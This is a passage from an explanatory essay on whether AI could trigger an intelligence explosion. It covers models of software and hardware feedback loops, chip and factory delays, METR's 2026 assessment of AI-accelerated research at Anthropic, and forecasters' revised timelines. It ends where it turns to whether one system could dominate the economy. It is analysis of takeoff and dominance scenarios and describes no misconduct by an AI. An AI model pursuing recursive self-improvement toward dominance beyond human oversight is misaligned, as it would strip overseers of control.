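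A better test would be how often small experiments give the right answer about large models. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports discouraging results from a University of Chicago team, which found that the algorithmic improvements that helped most at large scale also took the most compute to find and validate. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and AI might learn to do this better. If the test runs needed to predict a full-sized run shrank from a thousandth of its size to a millionth, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments.

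More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. This helps if experiments can stay the same size, but not if they have to keep pace with frontier models, because developers can use the same algorithms to train better ones. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers to measure how much less those with small budgets discover.

Even a real bottleneck could allow a burst of progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes a case with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold. At that speed, a year's progress would take about 12 days. Progress would then slow, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort stayed at its maximum. If β is 1 and efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, a 30-fold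 gain would take about six months instead of 22, and progress would then be back at today's pace. Such a burst would fit many definitions of an intelligence explosion, although under the growth equations it would count as a failure to accelerate.

### Tasks that resist automation

The slowest part of a process also limits how fast the whole can go. As Thorstad explains, if the steps that take nine-tenths of the time can be sped up without limit but the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. In AI research, the steps that can't be sped up might be choosing which problems to work on or judging whether a surprising result is real.

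But the human share of the work could fall below a tenth. In Tadepalli's model, research can keep accelerating if that share shrinks quickly enough, and World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes an economic model with a similar result.

Tadepalli used recent data to estimate whether it shrinks that quickly. The model has a separate r for capability and for efficiency, and the lower one determines the pace in the long run. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

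Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead used METR's time horizon, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work left to humans, based on how long skilled people needed for 96 of METR's tasks. Tadepalli then attributed a little under half of the time horizon's growth to software and the rest to extra compute, which gave capability returns of 3.45.

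Both figures are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from plausible ranges, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, because the ranges were a matter of judgement and the data came from the past. A more robust result is that the return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

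This result is surprising because people usually worry more about what AI can't do than about what it costs to run. It assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI and that nothing else about a task matters. But a good researcher may need only ten minutes to decide which experiment deserves a month of everyone's time. If AI were bad at such short decisions, the human share of the work would shrink more slowly than the time horizon implies. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't settle the argument about chips.

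AI might also speed up only some kinds of software improvement. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes that each use compute, with AI able to improve only one of them. If both use the same amount at the start, cutting the first one's use to zero would only double overall efficiency, just as unlimited labour only doubled output in the example above. Other improvements soon reach a limit. If a program already runs at half the maximum speed a chip allows, research can't make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly makes the improvements that take few resources to check and then slows down.

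They also roughly estimated how far current AI is from a self-sustaining acceleration while people still do part of the research. They measured AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), written by two of them, adds that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming.

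### Data and feedback

Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. AI can generate more text, but *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, cites evidence that models stop improving or get worse if developers simply keep training them on their own output.

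A more promising method is to use extra compute to get better answers than the model would normally give, then train the next version on them. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself and learning from the results. The method works when there is a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. A game has a winner, and a computer can check a proof or run a program. AI research has many such measures, such as whether a new method trains an equally good model with less compute. In biology, testing an idea often takes a slow and expensive experiment, and the result may still be unclear.

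AI self-improvement might speed up AI research while progress in other fields lags. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that raise economic output, and show that the first can accelerate without the second. For example, an AI that excels at shortening its own training runs might still be mediocre at developing drugs. This would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to achieve dominance through self-improvement.

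Genewein and colleagues think the lack of good tests could be one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement in general. Developers would need quick, detailed measurements of general intelligence above their own, and nobody knows how to make them. AI could help write and mark the tests, but a system that improves itself against a flawed test may only get better at that test.

They also suggest that AI trained mainly on human concepts may be unable to form important new ones. This looks less likely since 2026, when OpenAI's systems proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, which answered one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But results are easiest to check in mathematics, so the proof is weak evidence of how well AI would do without such clear feedback.

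### Long training runs

The largest training runs take three months or more, and adding a million AI researchers doesn't make a run finish sooner once it has started. Ord showed that growth can't reach infinity unless the time between generations shrinks rapidly towards zero. Burtsev shows that a fixed cycle also limits finite growth. If each gain produces a further gain 1.5 times as large when the next system arrives, the effect can grow by at most 50% per cycle, however much research happens in between. Over a year, that is at most about fivefold growth with a three-month cycle and about 38,000-fold with a two-week cycle.

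Developers can shorten the cycle by continuing to improve the same model after its main training, or by using better algorithms to make training itself shorter. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* offers the second method as a reason why long runs might not stop the acceleration. If training efficiency doubled four times, a developer could repeat a three-month run in under six days. But this would only reproduce the old model, while three months of training with the new algorithms would produce a much better one. Developers therefore have to choose between better models and more frequent ones. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much long runs would slow progress, and think it is unclear how much either method can shorten the cycle.

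In their own calculation, progress becomes ten times faster over 17 months, which leaves time for only five three-month training runs, one after another. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks, so it would have to come from improvements to an existing model or from a much shorter run.

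## The slower loop through chips and factories

The software loop runs on a fixed stock of chips. Some of the first people to model self-improving AI mathematically studied the opposite case, in which AI makes better hardware and software hardly matters.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined AI gradually joining the human computer scientists who make computing cheaper. (The halving rounds in Ord's retelling leave out the people.) The model has two equations:

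dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, which starts at 1; x is the computing power a dollar buys; and R is yearly spending on AI researchers. The constant a is set so that people alone would double x every four years. A larger community makes the price of computing fall faster, and cheaper computing lets each year's spending add more AI researchers. If one year's spending, at the starting price, would buy enough AI to match the whole human community, c reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5.

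Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations had broken down, and expected growth of at least a hundredfold instead. But his model is too fast even before that point. In it, a fixed number of researchers can keep making computing cheaper at the same rate forever, whereas chip research has become far less productive as the field has advanced. The model also leaves out factories, so every improvement becomes available as soon as someone thinks of it.

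The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to find out how weak the feedback could be. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), he first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, which he called "surely too optimistic". He then assumed that the speed and number of computers each rise only in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power then grows as the square of knowledge, and to his surprise this was still enough for knowledge to reach infinity in a finite time. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), he found that any exponent above 1 would do, which is the same threshold as for p. People still divide the hardware loop into his two channels, better computers and more of them, but he left out how long each takes.

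### Faster code on the same chips

The quickest way to get more from hardware is to write better code for existing chips, though strictly this is part of the software loop. Much of the work goes into kernels, small programs that control how a chip carries out a basic calculation, and AI has become very good at writing them.

The best-documented recent case is Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI designed, which is meant for running models rather than training them. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI-written code for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts. OpenAI gives no such figure for the whole model, which may have gained less. With AI help, the team also got three models outside its original plan running well on the chip within two months.

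In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) provide some outside evidence from visiting OpenAI's laboratory and following the tests. At some settings, the chip's output more than doubled in less than two weeks as the code improved. The chip's speed is harder to predict because it depends on fetching data before it is needed, and OpenAI leaves much of the tedious search for fast code to its coding agent, Codex. AI that can program well may therefore also let engineers choose hardware that would have been too awkward for human programmers.

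### From a design to a working chip

Better chips take longer. The design stage ends at "tape-out", when the designers send the finished plans to the factory. An advanced chip usually takes two to three years to get from first concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. OpenAI says that Jalapeño took nine months, and gives AI part of the credit. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Both figures could be right, since they are measured from different starting points, and both are well below the usual time.

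It is much less clear how much of the saving came from AI. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI had shrunk the circuits for matrix calculations by 10% and another kind of arithmetic circuit by 8%. These gains are useful but not explosive. Shan and colleagues accept that AI sped up the work, but they also credit a lot of money, sensible design decisions and an excellent team. When OpenAI and its partner Broadcom announced the chip in June 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that it was unclear whether they had used AI extensively.

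At peak output, the finished Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the Nvidia systems that OpenAI compared it with. OpenAI supplied the numbers, though Shan and colleagues checked some of the runs in person. They thought Nvidia's newer Rubin chip was a fairer comparison, and found that Jalapeño also did more work than Rubin for the same power. But these comparisons cover the whole chip, and most of its advantage may have nothing to do with AI's help.

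Two other reports from 2026 describe a much larger role for AI. Architect Labs, a startup, announced in August that its AI had designed and verified a complete AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification by two human architects. The design runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to imitate other chips, so nobody had to manufacture Redwood to run it. In November, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reported a processor called Frostbite with 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core. On tasks where AI had not also tuned the code, the figure was 3.83. Both figures come from the developer and are based on tests run before anyone had made the chip.

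If AI can do in two weeks what takes people two years, design will soon stop being the slow part of making a chip, but manufacturing will still be slow. By late August 2026, OpenAI's team had been testing actual Jalapeño chips for about three months, so the first ones arrived around six months after tape-out. OpenAI plans to start using the chip by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the production at the end of 2027. Even if an AI had designed Jalapeño overnight, most of the chips would still have taken about two years to arrive.

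The old chips already in use also dilute the gain from a new design. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses Nvidia's revenue to estimate that factories need about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist. Suppose a new design is twice as good as the old one. After a year of full production, the world's total computing power would be three times its starting level, compared with two times under the old design, a gain of 50%. A single developer could gain more by buying more than its usual share of the new chips.

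### Factories and electricity

Making more chips than existing factories can produce requires building new factories, which takes years. The chips then need data centres, and the data centres need electricity.

Electricity may be the tighter limit now. Shan and colleagues report that power, not money or floor space, currently limits OpenAI's computing. Connecting a data centre to the grid often takes longer than building it or obtaining the hardware, so some companies generate their own power on site. xAI relied heavily on on-site generation for its Colossus 2 data centre while the grid connection lagged far behind.

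If a company can't get more electricity, a chip that does 1.5 times as much work per watt lets it run 1.5 times as many AI researchers in the same building. Better chip design can therefore offset some of the delay in getting more power, if factories can deliver the chips.

### Three types of intelligence explosion

Davidson and colleagues split the hardware loop in two. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories. Each loop would probably start later than the one before it and add to it, so there are three main ways in which an intelligence explosion could happen:

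| Type of explosion | What AI takes over | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a model (months) | about 50% | 10^12-fold |
| AI-technology | Chip research as well | Making the new chips (many months) | about 75% | 10^18-fold |
| Full-stack | Chip production as well | Building factories (years) | about 90% | 10^23-fold |

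The chances are rough judgements about what would happen after full automation if nothing like regulation or war interfered. Chip research has good odds because its output has doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer doublings from AI labour alone, and fewer again as chips approach physical limits, but still more than one per doubling of effort.

The odds rise down the table partly because the returns from the two kinds of research add up. Suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chip design, so that neither could sustain an acceleration alone. The number of AI researchers that a given number of chips can run is proportional to software efficiency times chip quality. When research effort doubles in both fields, efficiency doubles 0.7 times and quality doubles 0.5 times, so the workforce doubles 1.2 times. Progress accelerates because each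 doubling of effort more than doubles the workforce. So even if the software loop falls slightly short of the threshold, the two loops together could still produce an explosion, though a slower one.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a whole economy. In its model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, output reaches infinity within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. As in Tadepalli's model, tasks that still need people don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes them over quickly enough.

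The argument depends heavily on that last condition. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest. Six years is also a short time in the chip industry. Jalapeño will have taken about three and a half years from the first hiring to most of its production, so fewer than two such cycles would fit in six years if run one after the other. Companies do overlap them, and OpenAI's second chip was already far along when it published the first one's results. But when cycles overlap, the second chip's designers can't use the AI that the first chip will eventually run.

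The last column of the table shows how far each explosion could go before it hit physical limits. "Effective compute" counts better software as if it were extra hardware. Recently, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues think software could provide about twelve factors of ten, or four such jumps. Five of those factors would make AI training as efficient as human learning, and the other seven are a very uncertain guess at how far it could go beyond that. Chips might add two factors of ten with current technology and six at the theoretical minimum of energy per calculation. Energy captured on Earth would allow about five more by powering a larger number of chips.

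These limits are so high that a slow hardware loop could eventually matter more than a fast software loop. Davidson and colleagues consider it fairly plausible that software would improve quickly at first, but that after a thousandfold gain, further progress would have to wait for new chips and factories. Strongly superhuman AI might then arrive only after a long industrial build-up. In a faster scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips so much that progress never noticeably slows. This second scenario, which I. J. Good's argument makes seem natural, depends on how much of the time it takes to build a factory is spent on thinking.

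The types also differ in who would control them. A software explosion alone could leave power with one country or even one company. The hardware loops would need the chip industries of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and a full-stack explosion would probably involve China and the Gulf states, which can expand industry quickly.

### What robots would change

Capable robots would let AI build the factories it designs, as well as mine the materials, run the plants and make more robots. Because twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, production could grow exponentially without any new ideas, and any improvement in the robots would make that growth accelerate. Shortages of raw materials would slow growth, though innovation has more than made up for them in the past. Davidson and colleagues estimate about an 80% chance that this loop could sustain an acceleration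 on its own.

Growth that accelerates can still start slowly. If the first doubling of robots and factories took a year and later ones were no faster, a thousandfold expansion would take ten years. Davidson and colleagues cite fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, as proof that matter, including brains, can copy itself very quickly. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and a chip factory needs machines made by other specialised machines. Robots would have to take over much of that production chain before the doubling time could fall very far. Robotics has also been one of the slower areas of AI to advance, which is why Davidson and colleagues expect this loop to come last.

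### How hardware affects the speed of a takeoff

A takeoff lasting days or weeks would end before it produced any new chips. Davidson and colleagues think the takeoff of minutes to days that Bostrom describes is very unlikely anyway, because compute is limited and training runs take three months. They think effective compute could conceivably double every day at some point, but only after a long acceleration had removed most of today's delays.

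Over a year or more, hardware matters a great deal, even if AI contributes nothing to it. Developers have recently increased the raw compute they use for training about 4.2-fold a year. Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation of software progress keeps the number of chips fixed. At the recent rate, training compute would grow more than sevenfold over those 17 months, as long as investors kept paying for it.

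This weakens the objection that too little compute for experiments would stop the software loop. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited AI labour can at most double research output, but that ceiling rises in proportion to compute. If compute for experiments also grew sevenfold, the ceiling would rise from twice today's output to about fourteen times. Progress would then be limited by how fast people and machines could make chips and connect them to power, which is slow compared with software but still faster than most legislatures act.

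## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

Most estimates of how an intelligence explosion would go start from AI that already does all the research. By 2026, AI was doing enough of the research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that outsiders tried to measure the effect. In the most thorough attempt so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the extra speed probably came from AI.

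### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic also showed the team test scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to try those models itself.

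The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

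Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the scores of released models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The best models are also nearing the limit of what the tests can measure, which makes any change of pace harder to detect.

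METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" which suggested that this might change soon.

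Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it also includes METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the full version. The 80% figure deserves less weight than the doubling because METR was able to publish the index scores behind the doubling.

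There were smaller problems too. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public account had been less alarming. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at roughly a factor of two, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the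 speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed that threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

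### Why twice the progress takes about ten times the labour

Cotra explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than making every researcher twice as productive.

A model's capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, any speedup in progress has to come from software. Suppose compute and software each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four, with compute still contributing one, software has to contribute three. If software had supplied two-thirds of the old progress, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and uses a factor of two to three.

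Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, so research output rises with the square root of labour. To get two to three times the output from the same compute, a company would need four to nine times the labour.

Faster progress then uses up the easy ideas faster. At the old pace, hiring made up for this. But the number of human researchers is still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at the new speed. Cotra guesses that after several months at that speed, Anthropic would need about ten times the labour it would have without AI.

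Making each researcher ten times faster is better than having ten times the staff, who would duplicate each other's work and wait for one another. Cotra compares the speedup to a bubble in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day outside.

The result depends on the elasticity, which is one of the most disputed numbers in the subject. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour can at most double research output, so software could never improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast. METR's central estimate is therefore evidence against a bottleneck that tight, as long as AI labour explains most of the acceleration. But METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3, which requires software to improve only about 1.5 times as fast. Three times the labour would be enough for that even with an elasticity of 0.5. METR's range is therefore consistent with both a severe shortage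 of compute for experiments and hardly any shortage.

### Surveys, code and research led by Claude

Anthropic's staff informally report that its internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate of ten. The agreement is less impressive because people are not good at judging how much AI increases their productivity.

In a randomised trial by METR (2025), experienced open-source developers working on their own projects took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they thought it was making them faster. The trial tested tools from early 2025 and is now out of date as a measure of AI. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described new data on how AI speeds up developers, and a slowdown is hard to reconcile with what METR later found at Anthropic. But the trial is still a good reason not to treat developers'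 impressions of their own speed as measurements.

In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse answer choices. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. Anthropic was using the survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low, but unreliable answers can hide a speed-up as well as exaggerate one.

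A larger poll followed in March 2026, when Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, counting only work they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls this plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

Counting code doesn't rely on people's impressions, but it can overstate how much research has sped up. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit share before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic's October securities filing, as Infobae reported it, put Claude's share at over 90% in September and the increase in code per engineer at over 45 times in the third quarter. If both multiples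 count code in the same way, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, and nobody thinks that research sped up that much in that time.

Anthropic admits that the factor of eight almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one type of error. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not bring Anthropic's next model four years closer, because the company would never have spent those four years on them.

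Tests of research skill are more relevant to self-improvement. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

That test has a fixed goal and is easy to score. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents more freedom to work on an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best results that the experiment allowed. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000. They designed their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result also didn't transfer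 cleanly to full-sized models, which is a common worry about small experiments.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what it would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. Anthropic's best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The improvement is more informative than the 64% itself, since every model was tested on the same moments. Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

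The broadest of these measures is the share of research that AI leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this estimate. Even if the ratings were right, Claude's work may account for much less than a quarter of the progress, because METR found that AI still contributed little on its own to the parts of training that matter most.

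### Time horizons and an earlier acceleration

METR's time horizon is a useful check because it covers public models from many developers. It measures the length of tasks, by how long they take skilled people, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon among public models has risen from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours now. Another year at this pace would increase it tenfold, to nearly seven working weeks.

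This pace is very fast, but not new. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, and *METR Time Horizons*, an article about an earlier update, gives about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. By this measure, most of the acceleration came before AI was doing much of the research.

Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability, including time horizons and its own index. The apparent cause was reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. People can therefore speed up progress a lot by finding one good new method, and some of what METR observed at Anthropic could have a similar cause.

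Time horizons don't show the compounding that an intelligence explosion needs, either. If AI were speeding up AI research more and more, the doubling time should eventually shrink, but so far it has stayed close to three and a half months. This is only weak evidence against compounding, because time horizons leave out unreleased models, which were the deciding factor at Anthropic. METR also has to keep inventing harder tasks, so it could easily miss a modest change in the doubling time.

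### How forecasters used METR's figures

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. Its members had been moving their forecasts later, but they moved them much earlier after METR's assessment.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Two simple calculations, which both attribute 80% of a doubling in pace to AI, give similar results. If the effects of AI and other causes add, AI alone raises the pace from 1 to 1.8. If they multiply, and the 80% is measured on a logarithmic scale, AI alone raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

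Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%. The group estimated that events were now five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

The group revised its forecasts accordingly. Its main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company forced to choose would keep its AI researchers over the best human ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happened, AI would go from automating AI research to outdoing experts at nearly everything within months.

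Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and judging experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
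| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because they all draw on METR's assessment of one company, that company's figures about itself, or both. The February date is the least convincing, because it comes from selecting rare runs of a model that had failed to predict the present. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They could not confidently explain why the model had been wrong.

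The surprise was real, since Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But Mowshowitz also thinks some people are now overreacting, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Three links in the loop

AI could take over AI research in 2027 without progress continuing to accelerate afterwards. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considers the two questions separately in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He sees strong evidence that full automation is closer, and moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating once it arrived.

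Davidson divides the loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Suppose each doubling of AI capability, on some suitable scale, gives two doublings of research labour; each doubling of labour gives half a doubling of total effort; and each doubling of effort gives 1.2 doublings of capability. The strengths of the links multiply, so one doubling of capability leads to 2 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2 more, and progress accelerates. If a shortage of compute reduces the effort gained per doubling of labour from 0.5 to 0.4 doublings, the product falls to 0.96 and each doubling of capability takes longer than the last.

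METR's assessment is most informative about how much labour better AI supplies. Quality-adjusted labour seems to have grown very quickly while the index rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress. Davidson had expected a rise of that size to add much less labour, and now thinks the link between the index and labour is much stronger.

The effect of labour on total effort is less clear. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. But Davidson finds it more plausible that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. Some new algorithms may work only at larger scales, in which case progress would slow if compute stopped growing. METR saw no significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted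 its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Davidson thinks the last link, from effort to better AI, is a little stronger than before, because some of the acceleration in late 2025 probably came from progress being easier. If AI didn't cause the acceleration, then unless hiring or compute for experiments also sped up a lot, the same effort must have produced more progress than expected. Anyone who accepts the acceleration but doubts AI's contribution therefore has to be more optimistic about the returns to research, and higher returns also strengthen the loop.

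Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way". This seems right, because the dispute is about what happens when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, whereas at Anthropic people still lead most of the research and the supply of compute keeps growing.

### From months to days

A doubled pace is still far too slow for a takeoff in days. Chan and colleagues used a doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency. If that was the pace before the acceleration, and software now improves 2.5 to 3 times as fast, the doubling time has fallen to about 50 days. Software would have to improve about 50 times as fast as it does now for efficiency to double every day.

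That could happen fairly quickly if the speed-up compounds. In Chan and colleagues' central case, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 50 days, fourteen doublings would take just under seven months and raise efficiency about 16,000-fold, and the next doubling would take about a day. But this calculation assumes full automation from the first day and returns to research that stay well above the threshold throughout. It also ignores the time that long training runs take.

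If r is 0.73 instead, with the same β, each doubling takes about 21% longer than the one before, and the same fourteen doublings take more than eight years. METR's figures can't be used to tell these two paths apart, because they compare the average pace of two periods and both paths begin with the same 50 days. But the difference would show up fairly soon after full automation. After three doublings, the next would take about three weeks on the fast path and about three months on the slow one.

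## Whether one system could pull far ahead and dominate the economy

The argument's second premise is that one system gets so far ahead that its rivals stop mattering. Hanson called this the real sticking point in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky.

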